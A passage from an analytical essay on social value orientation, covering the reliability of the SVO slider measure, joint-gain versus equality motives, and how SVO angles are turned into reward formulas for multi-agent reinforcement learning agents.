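|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and Murphy | 124 | about an hour | 0.72 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 46 | 1 week | 0.92 |
| Höglinger and Wehrli | 872 | 1 week | 0.79 |
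| Reyna and colleagues, no payment for choices | 155 | 1 week | 0.75 |
| Reyna and colleagues, payment for choices | 62 | 1 week | 0.35 |
| Bakker and Dijkstra | 88 | 3 months | 0.60 |
| De Matos Fernandes and colleagues | 495 at the start | 1 month | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| De Matos Fernandes and colleagues | 495 at the start | 5 months | 0.66 |

The original correlation of 0.92 is the highest in the table and comes from the smallest sample, so 0.7 to 0.8 is a better guess for retests a week or a month apart. The 0.35 is harder to explain. People might answer less consistently when money is at stake, but Murphy and colleagues also used real money when they got 0.92.

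De Matos Fernandes and colleagues ran the most informative of these studies. They drew 495 participants at random from a panel that represents the Dutch population and gave them the six items, with hypothetical payoffs, every month from January to June 2021. A third of the participants had dropped out by June, but their initial scores were distributed much like everyone else's. The researchers also removed inconsistent answers, including those of 80 people in the first month.

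Among the 230 people with usable scores in all six months, the intraclass correlation was 0.78, so roughly 78 percent of the variation in scores was between people and the rest was within the same person from month to month. Requiring responses to lie at least 40 from the centre, instead of 35, raised the correlation to 0.90 but would have meant discarding more than a third of all responses.

Scores moved by 5.0 degrees on average between the first two months and by 3.7 between the last two. (The paper's overall average of 3.36 fits its monthly figures only if everyone's first month counts as a change of zero.) The share of people who changed category also fell, from 17 to 9 percent a month. Participants may have become surer of what they wanted, or remembered their earlier answers. People near the border at 22.45° changed category most often.

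An intraclass correlation of 0.78 is high enough for comparing groups, but it leaves a single person's score quite uncertain. Scores in the Dutch sample had a standard deviation of 13 degrees, so a person's score on a given day typically lies about 6 degrees from their long-run average. Someone who scores 28° once could easily have an average of 20°, which is in a different category.

Most of this movement looks like noise in the answers rather than a change in preferences. If preferences drifted, correlations should fall steadily as the interval grows. In the Dutch panel they fell only slightly, from 0.75 between the first and second months to 0.72 between the first and fifth and 0.66 between the first and sixth. Ackermann and Murphy found a correlation of only 0.72 after an hour, when hardly anyone's preferences can have changed.

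Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, extended the test–retest period to as much as four years. Höglinger and Wehrli's 0.79 comes from the first two waves of the same panel. Frei and colleagues note that in those early waves the slider score correlated only weakly with self-reported prosocial behaviour, but considerably with how long people took to complete the survey. The score's stability may therefore partly reflect how a person deals with questionnaires.

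All these studies also repeated the same questions in much the same setting. Greiff and colleagues compared two one-sided choices that differed only in how people became the giver, but the scores correlated at only about 0.52. That is lower than the correlation in the Dutch panel after five months.

These details also vary between slider studies. In the payment scheme that Crosetto and colleagues attribute to the original measure, people give in a circle (A to B, B to C and so on), so everyone both gives and receives. They added a random draw within pairs as an alternative, because people in a circle might give more if they expect someone else to compensate them. The evidence for a stable trait is therefore strongest when people answer the same six questions under the same rules, and considerably weaker when the rules for dividing money change.

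## Two meanings of "prosocial": joint gain and equality

When Ackermann and colleagues offered people a single choice among four allocations, nearly three-quarters took the prosocial one, 85 for each person. This option has the largest total of the four and is the only one that gives both people the same amount. Someone who wants the pair to earn as much as possible would therefore choose it, and so would someone who wants the two to earn equal amounts. The prosocial options in the triple-dominance measure also have both features.

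The six main items of the slider are little better at separating the two motives. Murphy and colleagues calculated that a person who cares only about equality scores 37.48°, while a person who cares only about joint gain scores anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91°. The second person's score can vary because every option in item 5 has the same total, which gives them no reason to prefer one. The two people's choices otherwise differ only in item 4, where the first would choose 63/68 and the second 50/100. A score of about 37° is therefore compatible with either motive.

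### Two choices that separate the motives

Suppose a person can either take $10 and leave a stranger with nothing, or take $4 and give the stranger $4. In a second choice, the same person gets $4 either way and decides whether the stranger gets $4 or $9.

| What the person wants | (10, 0) or (4, 4) | (4, 4) or (4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| The largest total | (10, 0) | (4, 9) |
| The smallest difference | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
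| The most for themselves | (10, 0) | either |
| The biggest lead | (10, 0) | (4, 4) |

In the first choice, the person who wants the largest total chooses as a selfish person would. In the second, the person who wants equality chooses as a competitive person would and denies the stranger $5, even though giving it would have cost the chooser nothing.

The linear formula can't describe the equality seeker. Choosing (4, 4) over (10, 0) means giving up $6 so that the other person gets $4, which requires a weight of at least 1.5 on the other's payoff, or an angle of 56° or more. Choosing (4, 4) over (4, 9) requires a weight of zero or less. The only angles that allow both choices are on the left half of the circle, where people want less money for themselves.

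Under the "ideal angle" rule, someone with a 45° orientation instead chooses the allocation closest to 45°. This is (4, 4) both times, because equal payoffs lie exactly at 45°. The meaning of a 45° orientation therefore depends on the rule used with it, and the two common rewards for artificial agents also differ on this point.

### Van Lange's integrative model

Paul Van Lange proposed in 1999 that prosocial people want both joint gain and equality. In his integrative model, people weigh their own outcome, the other person's outcome and the equality of the two. Prosocial people give positive weight to the other's outcome and to equality, while competitors give negative weight to the other's outcome. Van Lange (2010) likewise defined a prosocial orientation as seeking to enhance both joint outcomes and equality.

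The formula of Ackermann and colleagues, with its inequality term written out, has these three parts:

V = s + α · o − β · |s − o|

As before, α is the weight on the other's payoff, while β is the weight on the difference between the two payoffs. For someone with α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, (10, 0) is worth 5.0, (4, 4) is worth 6.4 and (4, 9) is worth 6.9. They choose (4, 4) over (10, 0), but they also choose (4, 9) over (4, 4), which gives the stranger an extra $5. With either weight alone, they would have kept the $10.

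With these two weights, the button game becomes an Assurance Dilemma for Ann, because she would end up $4 behind Ben if only she pressed black. If she had the same α but no concern for equality, she would press black whatever he did. Two people who care equally about a partner's payoff can therefore react differently when the partner doesn't cooperate.

Daniel Eek and Tommy Gärling disagree with Van Lange. In *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations* (2008), they argue that equality is what matters to prosocial people. They had already tested this idea on students by adding a fourth option to the triple-dominance questions, with a larger total split unequally. Prosocial participants preferred the equal option. This is good evidence that joint gain isn't their only motive, but it doesn't rule out Van Lange's model, in which a person with a large enough β would make the same choice.

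A concern for equality may not be specific to prosocial people. In *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism*, Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006) found that individualists also demanded equal outcomes when people depended on each other. They suggest that norms of fairness may override a person's orientation. But an individualist could also demand equality for selfish reasons, since anyone about to get less than the others gains from equal shares.

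### The slider's secondary items

To separate the two motives, Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to the slider. Each item is again a line of allocations, and every line includes a point where both people get the same amount. In the table, the respondent's payoff comes first.

| Item | Ends of the line | Equal split, each | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100/50 and 70/100 | 81.25 | 70/100 |
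| 8 | 90/100 and 100/90 | 95 | same everywhere |
| 9 | 100/70 and 50/100 | 81.25 | 100/70 |
| 10 | 100/70 and 90/100 | 92.5 | 90/100 |
| 11 | 70/100 and 100/70 | 85 | same everywhere |
| 12 | 50/100 and 100/90 | 91.7 | 100/90 |
| 13 | 50/100 and 100/50 | 75 | same everywhere |
| 14 | 100/90 and 70/100 | 92.5 | 100/90 |
| 15 | 90/100 and 100/50 | 91.7 | 90/100 |

In six of the items, the option with the largest total is at one end of the line. That option favours the other person in three items and the respondent in the other three, so a respondent who always picks it is not simply being selfish or self-sacrificing.

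For each item, the researcher measures how far the respondent's choice is from the equal split and from the largest total, then averages each distance over the items. The index is the average distance from equality divided by the sum of the two averages. It is 0 for someone who always picks the equal split and 1 for someone who always picks the largest total.

A person can get a high index without valuing the other's payoff as much as their own. Anyone who follows the linear formula at an angle between 31° and 59° picks the largest total in all six items where the total varies. Someone who values the other's dollar at 65 cents therefore gets the same index of 1 as someone who values it at a full dollar. The items mainly test whether equality matters to a person in addition to the two payoffs.

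Murphy and colleagues calculated the index for 79 people who had answered prosocially throughout. They report that 54 percent were closer to equality and 45 percent were closer to joint gain, with one person exactly in between. The most common pattern was pure joint gain, at 29 percent, while people who leaned towards equality varied more in their choices.

These figures conflict with the reported median index of 0.571. If more than half of the people were closer to equality, the median would be below 0.5. Either the median or the two shares must be wrong, or the researchers reversed the scale in one of the calculations. The sample therefore shows that both motives are common among prosocial people, but not which is more common.

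### The economists' formula

Economists have their own model of a preference for equality. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt introduced it in 1999 to explain why people often share in bargaining experiments but behave selfishly in competitive markets. For two people, the formula of Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, is

U = s − a · max(o − s, 0) − b · max(s − o, 0)

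Here a is how much utility the person loses for each dollar they are behind, and b is how much they lose for each dollar they are ahead. (Fehr and Schmidt write α and β, but those symbols mean something else in Ackermann and colleagues' formula.) Only one of the two terms can apply at a time. If a person's own payoff is fixed, they are happiest when the other gets the same amount.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0 and less than 1. They also assume that a is at least as large as b, because people tend to mind being behind more than being ahead. If b is 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. If b were 1, they would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on a. Someone with a = 4 who is behind will give up $1 to reduce the other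 person's payoff by $1.25.

The formula is easier to compare with an angle when the terms are regrouped:

- when ahead, U = (1 − b) · s + b · o
- when behind, U = (1 + a) · s − a · o

The weight on the other's payoff is positive when the person is ahead and negative when they are behind. The linear formula gives this weight the same sign in both cases, so reproducing the preference takes two angles. For a person with a = b = 0.7, they are about 67° when ahead and −22° when behind.

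This person would score about 35° on the slider's six main items and count as prosocial. But with an angle of 35°, the linear formula predicts (10, 0) for the first of the earlier choices and (4, 9) for the second, whereas this person chooses (4, 4) both times.

In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. In experiments, many people give exactly half and very few give more. Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain this, but the linear formula can't, because it predicts that people give either nothing or everything unless their angle is exactly 45°. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person with b above 0.5 gives exactly half, since each dollar up to that point reduces an unwanted lead and each dollar beyond it puts them behind. However, the model can't explain why someone would give $3 out of $10, unless b is exactly 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some people's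 dislike of being ahead does not seem to grow linearly.

### Measuring each region separately

Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, developed the Equality Equivalence Test, which measures a person's attitude in the two regions separately. The test doesn't assume that preferences follow a particular formula, whereas the ring measure, as Kerschbamer points out, assumes that they are linear.

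In his experiment, each decider made ten choices between an equal allocation of €10 each and an unequal one. The unequal option paid the other person €13 in five of the choices and €7 in the other five. Within each set of five, the decider's own payoff from the unequal option rose from €8 to €12 in steps of €1. The point at which the decider switched from the equal to the unequal option in each set gave one score for being behind the other person and one for being ahead.

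Two of the choices show how the test works. A decider who takes (9, 13) over (10, 10) gives up €1 so that the other gets €3 more, and one who takes (10, 10) over (11, 7) makes the same trade. Someone who follows the linear formula either makes the trade both times or refuses it both times, whereas someone strongly averse to inequality makes it only when ahead, and so takes (10, 10) in both cases.

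Of 96 deciders at the University of Innsbruck, 92 answered consistently. About 95 percent of these 92 were at least as kind when ahead as when behind. About 66 percent were kind in both cases, which Kerschbamer calls altruistic, and 24 percent were kind when ahead but unkind when behind, as an inequality-averse person would be. Fewer than 7 percent were unkind in both cases.

Much of this kindness cost the participants no money. Almost half of them never gave up any of their own money to raise or lower the other person's payoff, so their choices also fit selfishness. The test assigned these participants a type based on the two choices in which their own payoff was the same either way, such as the choice between (10, 10) and (10, 13). They resemble the individualists on the slider who let the other person have 85 when they lose nothing by it.

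Inequality aversion looks less common here than among Murphy and colleagues' prosocial participants, but the two tests differ in how they classify people who care about both joint gain and equality. A person with α = 0.6 and β = 0.5 would choose the equal split in seven of the slider's nine secondary items. Kerschbamer's test would classify the same person as altruistic, because they would choose (10, 13) over (10, 10). The results are therefore compatible with Van Lange's view that many prosocial people care about both.

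The shares may also differ outside universities. Fehr and Charness, in *Online Appendix for Social Preferences*, compare students with Americans under 40 from a panel that broadly resembles the US population. The panel members gave more weight to equality relative to the total than the students did. Among the panel members, 16.2 percent were close to selfish, a much smaller share than among the students.

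### The case for a single angle

A single angle is simple and still ranks people usefully. People who want joint gain and people who want equality both score well above individualists on the slider, because both give up money for someone who has less when doing so costs them little. Most of the slider's six main items concern this situation. In three, the respondent never gets less than the other person, and in two others, the respondent gets less along only part of the line.

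The ranking also modestly predicts behaviour in a game. Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people complete the slider and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma once with an anonymous partner. People with higher angles cooperated more often. The correlation was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 percent of the variation in choices and is similar to what earlier studies with real payoffs had found.

Economists defend their models in much the same way. In a later reply to critics, Fehr and Schmidt said they had wanted a simple theory that others could use within more complicated models. Their formula has two parameters and leaves out the wish for a larger total, just as the angle leaves out equality. One number is often enough to rank people by how much they will give up for someone who has less, but it predicts poorly how they will treat someone who has more, since two people with the same score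 may make opposite choices between (4, 4) and (4, 9).

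## Two ways of turning the angle into an agent's reward

An agent needs a single number to maximise, so the designer needs a formula that combines the angle with everyone's rewards. Researchers have used two such formulas. In 2020, McKee and colleagues introduced the penalty form, which reduces the agent's reward for missing a target split. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced it with the projection form, which adds up the agent's own reward and the others' rewards with weights set by the angle.

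Both forms are still in use, and both are called SVO. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses the projection form. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of nine games for training agents, returns to the penalty form.

### The two formulas

Let r be the agent's own reward and m the mean reward of all the other agents. The outcome angle is then arctan(m / r), and the penalty form is

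U = r − w · |θ − arctan(m / r)|

Here θ is the target angle and w is the amount subtracted from U for each degree (or radian) by which the outcome misses that target. The agent's own reward counts in full at every angle. The others' rewards affect U only by making the penalty larger or smaller.

The projection form is

U = r · cos θ + m · sin θ

As McKee, Bai and Fiske point out, this is Griesinger and Livingston's formula with the mean of the others' rewards in place of a single other person's reward. Geometrically, U is the length of the projection of the point (r, m) onto a line at angle θ.

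Suppose an agent with an angle of 30° gets a reward of 3 and the others get 1 on average. The outcome's angle is 18.4°, which is 11.6° below the target. If w is 0.2 per degree, the penalty is 2.3 and U is 3 − 2.3 = 0.7. In the projection form, U is 2.6 + 0.5 = 3.1.

McKee, Bai and Fiske treat the two formulas as versions of the same thing. They describe SVO on three levels, following the vision scientist David Marr. At the computational level, SVO extends self-interest to include a group's interests. At the algorithmic level, an angle represents how reward divides between the agent and the others. The formula belongs to the implementation level, which they say is the only one that changed. If so, an agent with a given angle should have roughly the same goals under either formula.

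### Where the module sits

McKee, Bai and Fiske's agent has two parts that learn together, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions based on what the agent observes. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor learns to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. The SVO module takes all the players' rewards from the environment, computes U and passes it to the critic in place of the agent's own reward.

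The actor receives neither the angle nor U as input, so the angle can affect behaviour only through what the agent learns. In contrast, *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) includes the agent's latest intrinsic and extrinsic rewards among the network's inputs, so an agent could respond to them while it plays.

The penalty form needs one more adjustment, because an agent in these games collects no reward on most time steps. If nobody collects a reward on a given step, m / r is 0/0 and the outcome has no angle. If one of two agents picks an apple now and the other picks one on the next step, the first agent's outcome angle goes from 0° to 90° and is never 45°, although both end up with one apple.

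Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, had already met this problem with another kind of agent. Their solution was to compare running totals that fade over time. Each player's total e is updated by the rule

e(now) = γλ · e(one step ago) + r(now)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a second constant that sets how fast old rewards fade. McKee and colleagues use the same smoothing inside the penalty. If γλ is 0.95, the first agent's apple still counts as 0.95 when the other agent picks one a step later, and the outcome angle is 46.5°. If the other apple comes ten steps later, the first has faded to 0.60 and the angle is 59°. Two agents who take turns at long intervals therefore pay a penalty even if they end up with equal totals.

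The projection form works without smoothing, and Madhushani and colleagues don't use any. Because the formula is a sum, the discounted total of U is the agent's own discounted return times cos θ plus the others' mean discounted return times sin θ, so it doesn't matter whether the rewards arrive at the same step.

### The weight on the penalty

In the linear formula for people, the angle alone determines every choice. In the penalty form, the agent's choices also depend on a weight w, which the designer must set. At w = 0, the agent is selfish whatever its angle. If w is very large, its choices depend almost entirely on the split rather than the amounts, which is the "ideal angle" rule that MacCoun and Polcz describe.

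To choose w, McKee and colleagues trained groups of altruistic agents, with a target of 90°, under several weights and kept the one that produced the most reward for the group. This gave 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. They then used the same weights for agents with other angles. Guo and colleagues also tuned w at 90° and held it fixed while they varied the angle, using 0.5 for Cleanup. None of these values comes from data on how strongly people care about how rewards are split.

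The values are also ambiguous because McKee and colleagues don't give the unit of the angle in the penalty. They state target angles in degrees, but give the spread of angles in their populations in both degrees and radians. A weight of 0.2 per degree is about 57 times as strong as 0.2 per radian.

In the earlier choice between (10, 0) and (4, 4), where the agent's own reward is listed first, an agent with a target of 45° values the unequal option at 10 − 45w, with w measured per degree, and the equal one at 4. It therefore chooses (4, 4) if w is above 0.13 per degree, or 7.6 per radian. If the HarvestPatch weight is per degree, the agent chooses (4, 4). If it is per radian, the penalty on (10, 0) is only 0.16 and the agent chooses (10, 0). With the Cleanup weight of 0.1, it chooses (10, 0) in either unit.

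A rough calculation suggests that the angle is measured in radians. Groups of five altruistic agents in HarvestPatch earned about 1,550 in an episode of 1,000 steps, or about 0.3 per agent per step. The penalty for staying 45° off target is 0.16 per step in radians and 9 per step in degrees. A penalty of 9 would far exceed the reward from apples, while 0.16 is of the same order as that reward. The penalty in radians is small next to a single payoff of ten, but it isn't negligible, because it applies at every step while the smoothed rewards stay off target.

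Scaling the rewards can also change the agent's choices. When everyone's reward is ten times larger, the agent's own reward grows tenfold, but the outcome angle and the penalty stay the same. With a penalty of 0.2 per degree, an agent with a target of 45° prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0) but prefers (100, 0) to (40, 40). In the projection form, as in the linear formula for people, multiplying all the payoffs by ten changes no choices.

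### Same angle, different choices

The table compares the two forms for an agent and one other player, with w = 0.2 per degree. The values of U are listed in the same order as the options.

| Angle | Options (self, other) | Projection form | Penalty form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (5, 0) or (5, 5) | indifferent (5.0, 5.0) | (5, 0) (5.0, −4.0) |
| 45° | (10, 0) or (4, 4) | (10, 0) (7.1, 5.7) | (4, 4) (1.0, 4.0) |
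| 45° | (4, 4) or (4, 9) | (4, 9) (5.7, 9.2) | (4, 4) (4.0, −0.2) |
| 90° | (0, 1) or (0, 100) | (0, 100) (1, 100) | indifferent (0, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1) or (1, 1) | indifferent (1, 1) | (0, 1) (0, −8.0) |

The two forms disagree in every row. Three of the results hold for any positive weight w, in any unit. The result for (10, 0) versus (4, 4) holds only if w is above 0.13 per degree, and the result for (0, 1) versus (1, 1) only if w is above 0.02 per degree.

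At 45°, the projection form describes a person who wants the largest joint gain. An agent with the penalty form makes the same two choices as the person who wants equality, but the penalty is an odd version of that motive. Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends on the size of the gap between two payoffs, whereas the penalty depends on their ratio, so (4, 2) and (40, 20) get the same penalty. For outcomes without losses, the penalty also can't exceed 45w, or 9 in this example, so an agent that would get 4 from an equal split takes everything if that gives it more than 13. The penalty is also the same for (8, 4) and (4, 8), whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's model being behind usually hurts more than being ahead.

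At 0°, the projection form produces a true individualist, but the penalty form penalizes the agent whenever the other player gets anything. If w is above 0.02 per degree, the agent prefers (4, 0) to (5, 5), giving up one point of its own so that the other player loses five. Psychologists would call that choice competitive.

Guo and colleagues' results fit this reading. They trained some agents with the penalty form at 0° and others to maximise only their own reward. If 0° meant selfishness, the two kinds should earn about the same. In a mushroom-gathering game, the penalty agents' return was 6 and the selfish agents' was 232. In a mining game, the returns were 210 and 446. However, the penalty agents did slightly better in three apple-harvesting games, and differences in the training settings may explain part of the gap.

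At 90°, the projection form gives a pure altruist. The penalty form still counts the agent's own reward in full, and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as that reward becomes smaller relative to the others'. If the agent's own reward is 0, the penalty disappears as soon as the others receive anything. If it is 1, raising the other player's reward from 1 to 10 reduces the penalty by 7.9, but raising it from 10 to 100 reduces it by only 1.0. Writing outcomes as (own reward, other's reward), the agent prefers (10, 100) to (0, 1000). It also prefers (0, 1) to (1, 1), giving up its own reward even though nobody gains.

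The formula also fails when rewards are negative, because dividing m by r before taking the angle discards their individual signs. Negative rewards occur in both games in McKee and colleagues' study, where a beam subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent using it and 50 from that of the agent it hits. If everyone loses 1, the ratio is 1 and the outcome counts as a perfect 45°. If an altruistic agent, whose target is 90°, loses 1 while the others gain 1, the true angle is 135°, but the formula gives −45°. The agent is then treated as 135° from its target instead of 45°. A version of the arctangent that takes m and r separately avoids this, but McKee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both print the version with the ratio.

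It is therefore hard to accept that only the implementation changed. Both formulas widen an agent's self-interest in some way, but McKee, Bai and Fiske still describe θ as a target distribution of reward, which it isn't in the projection form. If an agent at 30° can divide ten with one other player, the penalty form with the same w leads it to give away 3.7, which puts the outcome exactly at 30°. With the projection form it keeps all ten, like the person at 30° who had $10 to divide. The angle is a target in the penalty form but an exchange rate in the projection form, and only the exchange rate matches what Griesinger and Livingston meant by an orientation.

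### Angles in larger groups

The ring and the slider both measure how a person treats one other person. Agents often play in groups of five or seven, where both reward formulas replace the other person's outcome with the mean outcome of everyone else. McKee and colleagues note that another summary of the others' rewards could be used instead. Choosing the mean strongly affects how to interpret an angle in the projection form.

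Suppose an agent in a group of five can take an action that lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the reward of each of the other four by 0.5. The group's total rises by 1, so an agent that wants the largest total should take the action. But the mean of the others' rewards rises by only 0.5, so at 45° the agent's U changes by 0.71 · (−1 + 0.5) = −0.35, and it refuses. It accepts only if tan θ is above 2, which means an angle above 63.4°.

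To maximise the total reward of a group of n agents, an agent has to weight the others' mean reward n − 1 times as heavily as its own, so tan θ = n − 1.

| Players | Weight on each other player at 45° (own reward = 1) | Angle that maximises the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.50 | 63.4° |
| 5 | 0.25 | 76.0° |
| 7 | 0.17 | 80.5° |

An agent at 45° in a group of five gives up at most 0.25 so that one particular co-player gets 1 more. A person who treated a stranger that way would have an angle of 14° and count as an individualist on both the ring and the slider. The label "prosocial" therefore fits an agent at 45° much better in a two-player game, such as the one McKee, Bai and Fiske used, than in a five-player game.

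The effect appears in the payoffs of one of Madhushani and colleagues' games, in which five players eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 to the player who eats it, a green one gives 0.4 to each of the five players, and a blue one gives 0.75 to each of the four others. The group totals are therefore 1, 2 and 3. An agent at 45° ranks the mushrooms in the opposite order, because it values red at 0.71, green at 0.57 and blue at 0.53. Blue overtakes red at 53°, and green is never the best at any angle between 0° and 90°. The three values match the 1 to 2 to 3 proportion of the totals only at 76°.

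These figures cover only the immediate reward. Green and blue mushrooms also take longer to digest, and what players eat affects which mushrooms grow back. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that even a selfish agent in a similar version of the game does better in the long run by eating green mushrooms, although agents often fail to learn this.

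In the penalty form, a 45° target means the same thing for any group size: the agent should get as much as the average of the others. Whether the agent accepts a sacrifice depends on the starting rewards. With w at 0.2 per degree, an agent that has 4 when the others also have 4 refuses to give up 1 so that each of them gains 0.5. If it has 8 and they each have 4, it accepts.

The mean also doesn't reflect how reward is divided among the others. An agent with a target angle of 45° and a reward of 4 is exactly on target if its four co-players have 4 each, and also if one has 16 and the other three have nothing. Someone who cares about equality would hardly see these outcomes as the same.

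It is unclear which group angle corresponds to a person's score on the slider, because the slider's choices involve only one other person. Someone who scores 45° might give each member of a group the weight they gave that one stranger, or might give that weight to the group as a whole.

### Reward sharing and inequity-averse agents

Designers were mixing agents' rewards before anyone called it SVO. Willis and colleagues describe the common version as a contract. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it ends up with

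U = s · r + (1 − s) · m

This formula is the projection form divided by cos θ + sin θ, with tan θ = (1 − s) / s. An agent that keeps all of its reward (s = 1) has an angle of 0°, and one that keeps half (s = 1/2) has an angle of 45°. If s is 1/n, where n is the number of agents, every agent receives the group's average, which researchers call a team or common reward. In a group of five, this again corresponds to 76°. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, though it can affect how easily an algorithm finds it.

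The conversion lets us express results on reward sharing as angles. Willis and colleagues looked for the largest share s that agents can keep and still do about as well as under a team reward. They started with seven agents that had learned to act selfishly and lowered s in steps. In an apple-harvesting game, the limit lay between 0.29 and 0.33, or roughly 63° to 67°. The group earned 540 on average at a share of 0.29, compared with 208 at 0.46, or about 50°. In Cleanup, the limit lay between 0.25 and 0.29, or roughly 67° to 72°. Agents in these games need an angle well above 45° to unlearn selfish behavior, but not the full 80.5° of a team reward.

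The required angle rises faster with group size in some games than in others. According to *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), cooperation among many players can require them to share almost all of their rewards, but in some games cooperation need not get harder as players are added if they can choose whom to share with.

McKee and colleagues presented SVO as a generalised form of reward sharing. They noted that earlier studies had usually given every agent the same mixture, and they wanted each agent to have its own. This changes how researchers use the parameter, but the penalty form is not mathematically reward sharing. It never gives an agent a share of what the others receive, and no choice of w turns it into a weighted sum. Their description fits the projection form, which came two years later.

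The penalty form is closer to the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, who adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to games played over many steps. With a for the dislike of being behind and b for the dislike of being ahead, as before, their agents maximise

U = r − a · (average shortfall) − b · (average lead)

The agent computes its average shortfall by adding up the amounts by which its smoothed reward is behind each co-player's and dividing by the number of co-players. It computes its average lead in the same way from the amounts by which it is ahead.

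Like the penalty form, this formula leaves the agent's own reward at full weight and subtracts something when the split is wrong, but it compares the agent with each co-player separately. If an agent has 4 and its co-players have 16, 0, 0 and 0, its average shortfall and average lead are both 3. This formula subtracts for both, whereas the penalty form at 45° subtracts nothing. The formula also has separate weights for shortfalls and leads. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05, so being behind reduced an agent's reward heavily and being ahead barely reduced it. The penalty form can't express this difference with its single weight, but its target is adjustable, so a designer can specify splits other than an equal one.

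## Whether the reward angle and the slider score are the same quantity

McKee and colleagues suggest that psychologists could use SVO agents as a modelling tool. To model a particular person, a researcher would have to choose the agent's angle θ, and the obvious choice is the person's slider score. The software of Crosetto and colleagues already does part of this by turning the score into a weight on the other's payoff in a linear formula, which is the projection form divided by cos θ.

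The argument for using a person's slider score as an agent's reward angle is that both are angles in the plane of one's own and another's outcomes, and both run from competitive to altruistic. An agent set to 45° would therefore seem to have the same orientation as a person who scores 45°.

The second premise is true, but it concerns only the order. Celsius and Fahrenheit both order days from cold to hot, but 30 degrees is a different temperature on each. The first premise leaves out that θ is the direction of a preference, whereas the slider score is the location of an average outcome. An agent that answers the slider's questions shows how much the two can differ.

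### An agent answers the slider items

The scores below are derived from the formulas, not from experiments with trained agents. Suppose a projection-form agent with one co-player always takes the option with the highest U. Because U is linear, it rises, falls or stays constant along each of the six lines. Unless it is constant, the agent picks an endpoint. Every endpoint is one of four allocations, so the values of U at those four determine all six answers.

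| Allocation (self/other) | U at 30° | U at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 85/85 | 116.1 | 116.1 |
| 100/50 | 111.6 | 93.3 |
| 50/100 | 93.3 | 111.6 |
| 85/15 | 81.1 | 55.5 |

The agents choose as follows:

| Item | Ends of the line | Agent at 30° | Agent at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85/85 and 85/15 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
| 2 | 85/15 and 100/50 | 100/50 | 100/50 |
| 3 | 50/100 and 85/85 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
| 4 | 50/100 and 85/15 | 50/100 | 50/100 |
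| 5 | 100/50 and 50/100 | 100/50 | 50/100 |
| 6 | 100/50 and 85/85 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
| **Mean** | | **84.17/75.83** | **75.83/84.17** |
| **Mean minus 50** | | **34.17/25.83** | **25.83/34.17** |

The first agent scores arctan(25.83 / 34.17) = 37.09° and the second scores arctan(34.17 / 25.83) = 52.91°. Their reward angles are 30° apart, but they choose differently only on item 5.

An agent's answer to an item changes at the angle θ where tan θ equals the cost, in dollars, of giving the other person one dollar. In item 6 this cost is 43 cents, so the answer changes at 23.2°. Repeating the calculation for the other items gives every score that a projection-form agent can get for θ between −90° and 90°, apart from ties.

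| Agent's angle | Slider score |
|---|---|
| −90° to −23.2° | −16.26° |
| −23.2° to 0° | −7.82° |
| 0° to 22.4° | 7.82° |
| 22.4° to 23.2° | 28.6° |
| 23.2° to 45° | 37.09° |
| 45° to 66.8° | 52.91° |
| 66.8° to 90° | 61.39° |

The score is a step function of the angle. Agents at 24° and 44° get the same score, while the scores of agents at 44° and 46° differ by almost 16 degrees. Six of the seven possible scores also appear in Murphy and colleagues' calculations for idealised respondents. The exception, 28.6°, exists only because the slider's payoffs are whole numbers. If the payoffs lay exactly on a circle, the answers to items 4 and 6 would both change at 22.5°.

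Copying a person's score into an agent can therefore change the person's type. A perfect altruist scores 61.39°, but an agent with that reward angle scores 52.91° and counts as prosocial. A perfect competitor scores −16.26°, but an agent with that reward angle scores −7.82° and counts as an individualist. Crosetto and colleagues illustrate their conversion with a respondent who scores 22.8° and so gets a weight of 0.42. An agent with this weight scores 28.6°, which the software would convert to a weight of 0.55.

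The example of 45° is one of the few angles at which the reward angle and the slider score can match. An agent with a reward angle of exactly 45° is indifferent among all the options in item 5, so it can score anything from 37.09° to 52.91°. If it picks the midpoint, 75/75, it scores 45°.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the range of possible scores is "squished" relative to the ring, and they argue that this doesn't harm the measure's validity. Their argument is reasonable when the aim is to compare people, but it doesn't justify treating the score as the angle in a reward formula.

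### Scores between the steps

The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82°, so many people answered just as an agent with a reward angle between 0° and 22.4° would. The other scores varied widely, and many fell between the steps, where a projection-form agent can score only if it is exactly indifferent between options on some item. For people, an in-between score implies noise, curved preferences, a concern for equality or some mixture of these.

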